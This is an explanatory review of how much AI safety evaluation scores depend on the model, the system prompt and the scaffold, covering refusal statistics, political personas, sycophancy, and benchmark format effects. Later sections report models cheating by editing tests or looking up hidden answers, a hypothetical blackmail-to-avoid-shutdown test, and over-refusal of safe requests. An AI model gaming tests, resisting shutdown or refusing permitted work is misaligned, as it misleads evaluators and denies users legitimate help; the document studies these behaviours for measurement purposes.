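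Type II sums of squares count only what each factor adds once the other is already in the analysis. This gives 162 for the model (25%) and 288 for the configuration (44%). The interaction is still 64 (10%), and the remaining 22% is overlap between the two factors, which is assigned to neither. A Type I analysis would give that overlap to whichever factor the analyst entered first, so the model's share could be either 25% or 47%. *partR2*, a paper on software for dividing up explained variance, also notes that a factor can explain a lot alone and very little once a related factor is in the analysis.

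A mixed model, meaning a statistical model with random effects, uses all the scores and doesn't need equal numbers in each cell. But it can separate two factors only if their levels overlap. In Bulut's data, 93 of the 111 AI models appeared in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. If a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, we can't tell from the data which is responsible for a good result. The software still produces a split, based mostly on the assumed distribution of the effects.

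Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on a connected core, made by removing runs until every remaining model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every remaining scaffold was used with at least two models. This left only 35 of the 166 runs. The model's share rose from 53% to 81% and the scaffold's fell from 38% to 14%. The core separates the two factors more fairly, but it covers only ten models and ten scaffolds, so part of the change could come from the change in which agents were included.

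### Why a few models give wide intervals

The precision of the model's variance component depends mainly on the number of models, because each one provides only one example of how models differ. Even if an evaluator measured every model's effect perfectly, the 95% interval for the variance of those effects would run from 0.39 to 6.0 times the estimate with six models, and from 0.36 to 8.3 times with five, assuming the effects follow a normal distribution.

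These limits also apply to the shares. If six models give an estimated share of 50%, and the evaluator somehow knows all the other components exactly, the interval for the model's share runs from 28% to 86%. With 20 models, it would run from 37% to 68%. Testing thousands more items on the same six models would not narrow the interval.

Published intervals are similarly wide. Kishore's simulation had 7,200 ratings but only three models, and the interval for the variance between models ran from 0.020 to 4.136 around an estimate of 0.077. For the connected core, Bulut used a parametric bootstrap, simulating 100 datasets from the fitted statistical model and re-estimating the shares for each. The intervals were 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the scaffold and 2% to 14% for the pairing. They support the conclusion that the model accounts for more of the variance than the scaffold in this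 group, but the scaffold's share could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third.

This uncertainty applies when the model is treated as a random factor. If the model is treated as fixed, uncertainty comes only from the items and repeats, but the share may not hold for another set of models. When Wang and colleagues included all five models on the task of finding facts in patient histories, the model explained 47% of the variation and the scaffold 25%. Among the three models in their main comparison, the scaffold explained more than the model.

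### When a Bayesian fit helps

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible different values are before the results are in, and updates it with the data. It is most useful when some cells have few runs or the design has gaps. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for evaluations with these problems, including ones with fewer than 20 data points. The framework is hierarchical, meaning it arranges the data in levels, such as items within subjects and subjects within models. The less data a group has, the more its estimate moves towards the average of similar groups. This is called partial pooling, and it stops a lucky result in a small cell from looking like a large interaction.

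The framework also handles tasks that AI models almost always pass or almost always fail. Luettgau and colleagues found this pattern when they ran four models on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, repeating each task ten times. Under a standard binomial model, success rates would cluster around a single value for each combination of AI model and difficulty, so they used a beta-binomial model, which allows each task to have its own success rate.

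A Bayesian fit produces many plausible sets of values, each covering all the variance components. An evaluator can calculate the model's share for each set and read the interval directly from the results. Hardy and colleagues use this approach to carry the uncertainty in their components through to their measures of ranking reliability. They use priors that favour moderate values, because sparse data can otherwise produce erratic variance estimates, especially when scores are close to 0% or 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses conventional methods but describes Bayesian ones as more principled for small studies.

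With only a few models, however, the prior can largely determine the estimated share. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues compare two models using a prior that puts a 95% probability on the standard deviation between models being below about 0.2 log-odds, or roughly 5 percentage points for scores near 50%. They call their priors mildly informative, and with thousands of answers per model, the prior barely affects the estimated scores. But two models provide very little information about how much models vary in general, so a share of variance calculated from this fit would depend heavily on the prior. An evaluator with so few models should repeat the analysis with wider priors and report how much the share changes.

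A prior also cannot replace missing comparisons. Hardy and colleagues point out that a Bayesian fit will produce estimates even for groups of models and scaffolds with no link between them, where the data cannot separate their effects. They therefore check which models and scaffolds overlap before interpreting the components. Their data contain few repeats of the same task with the same model and scaffold, so they report the three-way interaction and chance as a single residual.

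## How much do system prompts explain compared with the choice of model?

Published estimates of how much of the variation in scores system prompts explain range from about 2% to more than 90%, largely because researchers chose very different prompts and models to compare. The 2% figure comes from an experiment on refusals that Gupta and Tanwisuth published in November 2026.

Each of the eight families of system prompt told the model to put one thing first: answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking about unclear ones, relying on evidence, obeying higher-priority instructions, ignoring instructions inside quoted text, offering safe alternatives, or treating harmful text as material to analyse. Each family came in three levels of clarity. In the refusal family, the vague prompt told the model to be "safety-first", the explicit one described which requests to refuse, and the third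 added what to do in doubtful cases. The ten open-weight models each received 600 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones under every prompt. The requests came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound alarming.

### Better judgement or more caution?

A model may refuse more unsafe requests because it has become better at telling them from safe ones, or because it now refuses more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these two explanations. Gupta and Tanwisuth treat an unsafe request as the signal. The hit rate H is the fraction of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate FA is the fraction of safe requests that it refuses. Two numbers then describe the model's behaviour:

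d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Discriminability, d′, measures how differently the model responds to the two kinds of request, and is zero if the model refuses both equally often. The criterion, c, measures the model's overall tendency not to refuse, so a lower value means it refuses both kinds of request more often. Since z is infinite at 0% and 100%, Gupta and Tanwisuth add 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each count of requests.

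These invented figures show one model under three system prompts:

| | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Prompt that makes it more cautious | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Prompt that improves its judgement | 93% | 7% | 3.0 | 0 |

A benchmark containing only unsafe requests would give the last two prompts the same score.

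The real prompts mostly changed the criterion rather than d′. The average criterion was 0.553 under prompts that put answering first and 0.302 under prompts that put refusal first. A model with the average d′ of about 2.4 would refuse roughly 74% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones under the answer-first prompts, compared with 81% and 7% under the refusal-first prompts. Clearer prompts also made models more willing to refuse, lowering the criterion from 0.506 to 0.363, while d′ hardly changed. Some prompt families differed in d′, with answer-first prompts averaging 2.46 and evidence-first prompts 2.25, but which family had the higher d′ varied from model to model.

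### From partial η² to a share of the total

Gupta and Tanwisuth report partial η², which leaves the other factors out of the denominator. Their F values make it possible to recover ordinary shares. An F value is the effect's sum of squares per degree of freedom, divided by the residual's. Multiplying it by the effect's degrees of freedom therefore gives the sum of squares in units of the residual mean square. For the criterion:

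model: 395.0 × 12 = 4,740

prompt family: 16.61 × 7 = 116

clarity: 33.67 × 2 = 67

residual: 290

Every model appears under every combination of family and clarity, so these add up to the total, 5,213. Prompt family accounts for 116 of that, or 2.2%, and leaving clarity out of the total would only raise this to 2.3%. The rest of the table shows the same calculation for d′.

| | d′: partial η² | d′: share of total | c: partial η² | c: share of total |
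|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 91% | 0.942 | 91% |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.7% | 0.286 | 2.2% |
| Clarity | 0.014 | 0.1% | 0.188 | 1.3% |
| Residual | | 8.5% | | 5.6% |

Prompt family's partial η² of 0.286 is far larger than its 2.2% share because most of the total variation is between models.

The statistical model has no term for the interaction between model and prompt, so any interaction is part of the residual. For the criterion, the residual is larger than family and clarity combined. Prompts could therefore matter more through effects that differ between models than through their average effect, or the residual could be mostly noise. It's impossible to tell which from the published figures, because Gupta and Tanwisuth pooled the three wordings of each prompt before the analysis, which left one score per combination.

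The 91% attributed to the model also depends on which models were compared. They range from one with four billion parameters to the leading commercial models, and their average d′ ranges from 0.98 for a DeepSeek distillation to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both ends of that range are doubtful. Gemini's score is based on no more than 30 XSTest requests and none of the HarmBench requests that the open-weight models were also tested on. The two lowest scorers are DeepSeek models trained to reason at length before answering, and a limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) per response may have cut off some of their responses before they reached a refusal.

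The contrast between the two measures is better supported. When Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, prompt family still had a larger partial η² for the criterion (0.215) than for d′ (0.060), though only eight of those requests were unsafe.

The labels are another source of error. The main judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was also one of the 13 under test. A human rater checked 105 responses and agreed with the final labels on 72 (68.6%). The labels matched for 18 of the 21 responses that the rater called refusals, the label that matters most here, but for only 5 of the 27 responses that declined the dangerous part of a request and offered something safe instead. All 105 responses came from the three commercial models, so nobody has checked the labels for the other ten.

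Even with perfect labels, d′ would be too low for a model that answers dangerous requests with safe alternatives, because everything except an outright refusal counts as a miss. It also doesn't capture much of what the prompts changed. Prompts that put clarification first raised the proportion of responses asking a question from 32.3% to 47.4%, while refusal-first prompts raised refusals only from 15.5% to 20.8%. The 2.2% is therefore a share of the variation in refusal alone, under fairly mild instructions.

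### Larger effects when models use tools

*Mind the GAP* (2026) reports much larger prompt effects on whether six models act safely when they can call outside tools. It compares a neutral system prompt with one that reinforces safety and one that encourages tool use. Claude's rate of safe behaviour ranged from 74% to 95% across the three prompts, and GPT-5.2's from 16% to 73%. The other four models' rates varied by 29 to 45 percentage points.

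The paper takes Claude's narrow range as a sign that its safety comes mostly from training, and GPT-5.2's wide range as a sign that much of its safety depends on the prompt. Part of the contrast comes from the percentage scale, though, because a model that already scores 74% has little room to improve. Going from the worst prompt to the best multiplies Claude's odds of behaving safely by about 7 and GPT-5.2's by about 14. GPT-5.2 is still more sensitive to the prompt, but its range is only 1.4 times as wide as Claude's in log-odds, compared with 2.7 times in percentage points.

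Despite this interaction, Claude is the safer of the two under every prompt tested, since its lowest score is one point above GPT-5.2's highest. But switching from a safety-reinforcing prompt to a tool-encouraging one would lower Claude's score by 21 points and GPT-5.2's by 57.

### Political personas

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (July 2026), Bućan, Sočec and colleagues reported nearly the reverse of the refusal result. They gave seven commercial models a 70-item political questionnaire ten times under each of 13 conditions. One condition had no persona. In the other twelve, the system prompt described an ideological character for the model to adopt: economically left or right, socially libertarian or authoritarian, each at three intensities from moderate to hardline. The models had to answer each item on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to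 strongly agree. The researchers averaged the answers to get positions on several axes, two of which were the main outcomes.

| | Economic axis | Society axis |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 88.2% | 93.1% |
| Model | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Interaction | 8.4% | 5.1% |
| Remainder | 1.0% | 1.1% |

Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the persona's share is high partly because they chose personas to span the ideological range. They argue that the model's low share is a real finding, because a model with rigid guardrails would have held the same position under every persona and raised the model's share. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model that ignored every persona would be to the right of the others under left-wing personas and to their left under right-wing ones. These differences would largely cancel in its average, so most of its rigidity would appear in the interaction between model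 and persona, which is indeed three to seven times as large as the model's main effect.

Part of the interaction is that some models moved further than others. The average distance from a model's own baseline ranged from 24.0 points for DeepSeek V3.1 to 33.3 for Kimi K2, on axes from 0 to 100. Some models also stopped responding to stronger instructions. Five of the seven gave less left-wing economic answers as a "radical" left persona than as the intermediate one.

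Models also reacted more alike to extreme prompts than to moderate ones. Bućan and colleagues measured how far each persona shifted a model's answer to each question, then correlated these shifts between pairs of models. The correlations averaged 0.34 to 0.46 for the moderate personas and 0.66 to 0.81 for the hardline ones. An ordinary product prompt is probably closer to the moderate end, where one model's reaction predicts another's less well. However, small shifts are noisier, and noise alone would lower the correlations for the moderate personas.

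To test whether long prompts shift answers whatever they contain, Bućan and colleagues wrote a politically neutral persona as long as the hardline ones. It moved DeepSeek by 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 for four hardline personas, which rules out length as the main cause of the shift, at least for that model. The forced-choice format is a bigger concern. Models chose the neutral answer 38% of the time without a persona and 2% of the time as the radical left character. They could have hedged in free text, so the questionnaire may exaggerate how far the personas moved them.

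The split can reverse when a study keeps the persona fixed and varies the wording of the questions. Bućan and colleagues cite one such study, an audit of 26 models by Sakhawat and colleagues (2026), which attributed more than 90% of the variance to the model.

### Does a persona protect a model from its user?

A system prompt might also change how a model responds to other influences in the conversation. In August 2026, Fu, Meng and colleagues tested this with 450 policy dilemmas in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They varied whether the model learned the user's political identity and whether the user stated an opinion. For five of their 13 models, they also varied which of three political personas the system prompt assigned. Models answered in free text, and a panel of three models rated each answer from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). Two of the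 three raters were also among the 13 models tested.

The assigned persona accounted for between 11.2% and 24.9% of the variation in these ratings, depending on the model. The user's identity accounted for 4.2% to 14.5%, and the user's opinion for 4.5% to 6.9%. No interaction accounted for more than 4.2%, so the effects of the persona and the user's signals were mostly additive. Fu and colleagues also found that the persona explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far the user's signals moved a model from its own baseline. Assigning a centrist persona to stop a model from flattering its users would therefore change the model's starting position but do little to stop users from shifting it.

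These shares are lower than those in the questionnaire study partly because Fu and colleagues kept every dilemma separate, whereas Bućan and colleagues averaged over their questions first. Differences between dilemmas made up most of a residual of 58% to 66%. Without the residual, DeepSeek V3.1's share would rise from 24.9% to 64%.

The small interactions are also different from those between models and prompts. Fu and colleagues analysed each model separately, so their figures describe how parts of the context combine within one model and don't measure how much the choice of model explains. Their other results suggest that models react very differently to the same context. When the system prompt described the user's identity, the gap between a model's strongest shifts to the right and to the left was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 and 4.0 for Mistral Small 3.2. When the user stated an opinion,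 the gap was 10.3 points for Llama 3.3 and 1.1 for Qwen3-32B, while Kimi moved away from the user's opinion, with a gap of −5.2. Across all 13 models, those that responded most to identity tended to respond least to opinion (the rank correlation was −0.76). A ranking by susceptibility to flattery would therefore depend heavily on whether the test prompts gave the user's identity or the user's opinion.

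The exact sizes of these shifts are less certain. In a check of 100 answers to prompts containing both identity and opinion, the judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings.

### Rewording without changing the instruction

All of these prompts asked for different behaviour. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, varied both the content and the wording of their prompts. They asked seven models to play a person with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and wrote each description in three equivalent forms: as ordinary text, as ratings on a seven-point scale, and as a paraphrase with the information in another order. Each model then wrote about a working day and filled in a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three of the models also rated the symptoms visible in every story, including the ones they had written.

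The persona explained 92.3% of the variance in the questionnaire scores, the model 0.3% and the wording 0.5%. For the observers' ratings, the figures were 89.5%, 2.6% and 0.6%. Wording mattered more than these small shares suggest. On the questionnaire, the moderate persona scored 21.1 when described in text and 15.1 when described by ratings, a difference of six points on a 36-point scale. The high-symptom persona showed the opposite pattern, scoring 28.2 with text and 30.1 with ratings. These effects partly cancel in the average for each wording, and the statistical model had no interaction terms, so much of wording's influence went into the residual. Wording's share is also small because the personas' average scores differ so widely, from 1.2 to 29.0.

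The model's share hides differences in the same way. Observers rated the moderate persona at 10.0 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 played it and 18.6 when GPT 5.1 did.

There is less evidence on how rewording affects alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception, sycophancy or blackmail. In *Mind the GAP*, switching between an "explicit" and a "goal-only" version of the prompt changed the rate of safe behaviour significantly for only one of the six models, GPT-5.2, by 10 points. The neutral persona also barely changed DeepSeek's political answers. Both results suggest that rewording has little effect, but neither test used a wide range of rewordings.

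Small experiments can't fill this gap, because the behaviours are erratic and the effects of rewording are probably modest. If a model misbehaves in half of its runs, four runs per rewording give a rate with a standard error of 25 percentage points. Estimating the difference between two versions to within 5 points takes about 770 runs of each. An evaluator who compares 20 harmless rewordings with the original, at the usual 5% significance level, should expect one to appear statistically significant by chance. If all the runs use the same two or three scenarios, even a precise result may apply only to those scenarios.

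Rewording a system prompt may also change how a model misbehaves without changing how often. For example, a test might give a model the chance to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and count only threats sent to the executive. If a reworded prompt leads the model to send the same threat through a colleague, the measured rate of blackmail falls even though the model blackmails just as often. To notice this, the evaluator has to read the transcripts or score direct and indirect threats separately. Deleting an instruction also shortens the prompt, so replacing it with a neutral sentence of the same length helps separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of length.

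### System prompts compared with safety fine-tuning

The "model" share in these studies covers every difference between models, including size, architecture, general ability and safety training. It therefore doesn't show how much of a model's caution comes from safety training, or whether an operator could get the same result with a well-written system prompt. Answering those questions requires testing two versions of the same model, one with extra safety fine-tuning and one without, under the same system prompts. If the versions come from different base models, or if one often runs out of tokens before answering, the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the training.

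The comparison should also include safe requests. In an invented example, the fine-tuned version refuses 95% of unsafe requests and 50% of safe ones, while the original version with a careful system prompt refuses 90% and 20%. The fine-tuned version refuses more unsafe requests, but its d′ is 1.6, compared with 2.1 for the prompted version, so most of what fine-tuning added is caution. Gupta and Tanwisuth's results suggest that prompts also work mainly by changing caution. An operator who needs a model to be better at recognising dangerous requests would therefore probably do more by changing models than by rewriting the prompt, although the results do not show whether safety fine-tuning explains why some models are better at it.

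Prompts and training may also differ in how long their effects last. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues repeated their measurements during 18-turn conversations. Between turns 6 and 18, the models' answers to the symptom questionnaire barely changed, but observers' ratings of the high-symptom persona fell by an average of 3.5 points (1.6 for Claude and 5.5 for GPT 5.1). The models still described themselves as the prompt instructed but behaved less and less that way. If safety instructions fade similarly, a test that ends after one exchange will overstate a system prompt's effect, and by different amounts for different models.

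## How much do scaffolds change measured safety, and does it depend on the model?

A system prompt adds text to what a model reads. A scaffold can also remove text, split a question across several calls, or make the model criticise its own draft. Gringras measured how much scaffolds change safety scores by giving six models the same 2,617 test items in four configurations. In a blog post about the study, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, he traces the idea to a 2024 exercise in which American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same maths problems on the same model and got different scores. The testers found that they had extracted the answers differently and set different limits on response length.

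The study first appeared in March 2026. The 1 October revision analyses 60,112 of the 62,808 answers collected and corrects several of the original figures.

### The four configurations

In the direct configuration, which is the baseline, the model receives the benchmark's instructions as its system prompt and one item as the user's message. It answers in a single call.

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", lets the model write a thought, use a tool and read the result, for up to five rounds. The tools were a calculator, a notepad and a text search that covered only the prompt. Models used a tool in 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct runs with usable records, so about three quarters of these runs were a single call to the model with extra instructions.

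In the multi-agent scaffold, the model drafts an answer, a second copy of the same model (the critic) checks the draft for unsafe, biased, flattering or false content, and the first copy may then revise the draft once.

Map-reduce starts with a call that breaks the item into sub-questions. Separate calls, known as workers, each answer one sub-question without access to the original item. A final call takes the original item and the workers' answers and produces the result.

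Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. BBQ tests for social bias with short passages about people. Some passages contain the answer. Others are ambiguous, and the correct response to those is that the answer is unknown. The sycophancy test describes a user's views and checks whether the model simply agrees with them. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest with OR-Bench, another collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. A model scores well on it by answering the 375 safe requests and refusing the 125 unsafe ones.

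### Small averages can hide large effects

Without a scaffold, models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each scaffold added to or subtracted from that rate. The rows for single benchmarks include only items scored both with and without the scaffold.

| | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four benchmarks | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
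| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 items. Gringras had decided in advance to treat changes of less than 2 points as practically no change. The averages for ReAct and multi-agent met that standard, but only four of the twelve results for single benchmarks did. The critic's average effect is small because gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy mostly cancel a large loss on BBQ.

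These score changes also reflect different behaviours on different benchmarks. On BBQ, the critic made models too cautious rather than more prejudiced. When the passage contained the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while on ambiguous passages it rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. Map-reduce did increase bias in at least one model, DeepSeek V3.2, which chose the biased answer on 28.9% of ambiguous passages, up from 2.7%. On XSTest and OR-Bench, map-reduce raised the average score partly because models refused less. GPT-5.2's refusals of safe requests fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's refusals of unsafe requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. Because three quarters of the requests are safe, a model can improve its score by refusing fewer requests of both kinds.

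A further experiment with 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA items suggests that the wording of a scaffold's internal prompts matters more than the number of calls. Gringras ran four-call chains that differed only in how insistently they told the model to look for bias or misconceptions. With minimal instructions, BBQ accuracy stayed within 4 points of the baseline for all six models. With the most insistent instructions to look for bias, it fell for all six, by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. Insistent instructions to look for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by 0.4 to 18.7 points. Adding a bias check to a pipeline could therefore lower the pipeline's score on a bias benchmark, mainly because the model starts answering "unknown" when the passage gives the answer.

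### The same scaffold affects models differently

The effect of map-reduce ranged from a loss of more than 15 points to a slight gain. The direct column gives the percentage of safe answers without a scaffold, and the others give the change in points.

| | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
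| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0 | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy test) | 89.6 | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

The differences are larger on individual benchmarks. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score rose by 9.7 points with the critic and fell by 37.8 with map-reduce, a range of 47.5 points for the same weights and questions.

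Gringras also calculated shares of variance, treating every safe or unsafe answer as a separate observation:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model × benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold × benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model × scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Residual | 77.6% |

The shares add up to 98.6% rather than 100%, mainly because Gemini's missing sycophancy results make the factors overlap, and Type II sums of squares don't count the overlap towards any factor. The scaffold's share is small despite the 7.3-point effect of map-reduce because the total includes all the variation between individual yes-or-no answers.

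The interaction between model and scaffold accounts for as much variance as the scaffold's main effect. The residual also contains a three-way interaction between model, scaffold and benchmark, which accounts for about 0.8% of the variance. Together, the terms that involve the scaffold account for about 3.3%. Roughly two fifths of that comes from terms that also involve the model, and about 70% from terms that also involve the benchmark (the three-way interaction counts towards both). The effect of a scaffold therefore depends on the model, but even more on which kind of safety the benchmark measures.

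In the sycophancy tests, map-reduce raised the average proportion of answers that resisted the user's view by only 0.4 percentage points across the five models tested, but this average hides large changes in opposite directions. Opus 4.6's proportion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8% on the same items. Opus's lead shrank from 38 points to 2.4.

The difference between the models may come from how they wrote the sub-questions. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions in its sub-questions for 50.4% of items, compared with 25.8% for Llama 4. Opus resisted the user's view 46.0% of the time when it left these details out, close to its score without a scaffold, and 18.7% of the time when it included them. The figures for Llama 4 were 35.8% and 12.4%. By leaving out the user's views more often, Llama 4 may have made its workers' answers less partisan.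 However, Gringras did this analysis after seeing the results, and the items where a model mentioned the user's views may have differed in other ways.

Scoring also accounts for part of Opus's loss. The study counts an unreadable answer as unsafe, and 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers under map-reduce were unreadable, compared with 0.3% without a scaffold. Excluding unreadable answers reduces Opus's loss on the three multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 to 10.7 points.

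### Losing the answer options

Map-reduce lowered scores most on TruthfulQA, where Gringras had predicted that scaffolds would make no difference. To find out why, he traced the text passed between calls in 150 map-reduce runs. Option markers such as "(A)" appeared in half of the items going into the first call but in no more than 4% of any worker's prompts. The workers were answering open questions, and the final call then had to match their answers to a list of options the workers had not been given.

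He then gave the options back to the workers on 100 TruthfulQA and 100 BBQ items. Opus had given 189 safe answers without a scaffold and 157 with map-reduce, and restoring the options brought it back to 186. This recovered 91% of Opus's loss, 66% of DeepSeek's, 63% of Mistral's and 40% of GPT-5.2's, but none of Llama 4's, so an operator can't assume that a fix tested on Opus will work on Llama. The workers were also told to consider the options, and that instruction may account for some of the recovery. The first version of the study attributed 40% to 89% of the map-reduce loss to the change of format, but the revision omits this estimate.

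Extra reasoning on its own did not cause the loss. When five models reasoned step by step on 200 items with the options still in view, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points. On the same items, map-reduce lowered scores by 5.5 to 30.0 points.

The workers had lost their answer options, so Gringras tested how much the format matters when no text is missing. He gave five models 220 items in both formats and collected 4,400 answers. Two of the five question sets were controls: one about how AI works, and MMLU, a general knowledge test.

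| | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Changing the format therefore moved the safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, compared with average effects of less than a point for ReAct and the critic. Half of the answers in each format came from a chain of several calls that each contained the full question. The chain made almost no difference. In multiple choice, 772 of 1,100 answers were safe or correct both with and without it, and the open-ended totals were 837 with it and 843 without.

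The effect of question format also varies by model. Opus's sycophancy score, where higher means less sycophantic, was 42.1% on multiple-choice questions and 75.0% on open ones, a difference of 32.9 points. GPT-5.2's score differed by only 2.9 points (57.1% and 60.0%), so Opus was the less sycophantic of the two only on open questions.

Only the open-ended answers needed a judge, and a lenient one could have inflated their safety scores. The controls make general leniency less likely because neither score rose, but they don't rule it out for particular benchmarks, since each had its own scoring instructions. The BBQ gap has fallen from 16.2 points in the first version to 4.8 because the multiple-choice score rose from 83.0% to 94.3% while the open-ended score stayed the same.

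### The parser bug, the composite score and other limits

In a side experiment, Gringras compared three popular toolkits for building agents: CrewAI, LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK. CrewAI and the Agents SDK appeared to differ by 48 points on the questions about AI, mostly because of a scoring error. The scoring code searched each response for a capital letter standing alone, so it mistook the pronoun "I" in sentences like "I can determine that..." for the chosen option. The Agents SDK's responses often contained an "I" because they averaged 765 characters, while CrewAI's were usually a single letter. Once the code accepted only valid option letters, the gap fell to 15 points, which he attributes to remaining differences in response format.

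The same experiment's code also left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts, so no model ever chose "unknown" and the toolkits seemed to make models more biased. Both errors produced plausible results, but neither affected the main study, whose code checked for valid letters and included the options.

The main study also provides little support for ranking models by a single overall safety score. The ranking's generalizability coefficient across scaffolds and benchmarks is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The paper's first version reported 0.000, and reanalysing the data without the exclusions gives the same value. Dropping the sycophancy test raises the coefficient to 0.58. The calculation covers only five models and four benchmarks, too few to tell whether an overall score would be useless or quite reliable. Gringras therefore proposes a scorecard that lists each combination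 separately.

Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six tested models, also helped to build the evaluation, so choices about prompts or answer extraction could have favoured it unnoticed. Without Opus, the average map-reduce loss falls from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the small effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer statistically significant. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy questions. A settings error limited all responses to 1,024 tokens, although the plan had allowed 2,048 for scaffolds, so some scaffolded answers may have been cut short.

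The scaffolds were simple, and a ReAct agent with web access and real files could behave very differently from one with a calculator and a notepad. Gringras cites a study of 750 tasks for embodied agents, such as robots, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model.

### When agents have a chance to cheat

These benchmarks mostly score answers to questions, but an agent can also do harm through its actions. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers without a scaffold don't necessarily predict how it behaves inside one, because the scaffold changes what the model reads, what it can produce and what it interacts with. The paper calls its evidence preliminary. More direct evidence comes from experiments that give agents tools and an opportunity to cheat.

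In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) varied both the scaffold and the prompt. They changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. They tested eight models in a minimal scaffold and a fuller one with more tools. The fuller scaffold increased cheating on large software projects from SWE-bench. On shorter puzzles from LiveCodeBench, it increased cheating for most models, with OpenAI's o3 as the main exception. For the puzzles, the fuller scaffold also allowed 25 turns instead of 10, so the extra tools may not be the only cause.

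The default scaffolds also make it harder to compare the two kinds of task. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of altered SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the corresponding puzzles, but it used the fuller scaffold for the SWE-bench tasks and the minimal one for the puzzles.

Instructions had a large effect, especially on GPT-5. On one version of the puzzles, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest prompts. A prompt telling them to stop and report flawed tests reduced this to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. On the SWE-bench tasks, an option to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Making the test files read-only worked well for Opus 4.1 in particular, because it mostly cheated by editing them. GPT-5 and o3 also used other methods, such as writing code that recognised a particular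 test. A scaffold restriction is therefore likely to affect models differently if they cheat in different ways.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models with each of three system prompts, keeping the scaffold fixed. In each of 23 hacking challenges, the agent had to break into a practice server to find a hidden string. Cheating meant looking up a published solution or searching the test environment for the answer. The standard prompt prohibited this, and the severe prompt listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The table shows the percentage of challenges on which selected models tried to cheat.

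| | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2 | 8.7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5 | 30.4 | 8.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 52.2 | excluded | 43.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 17.4 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| Average of all models | 33.0 | 18.6 | 8.5 |

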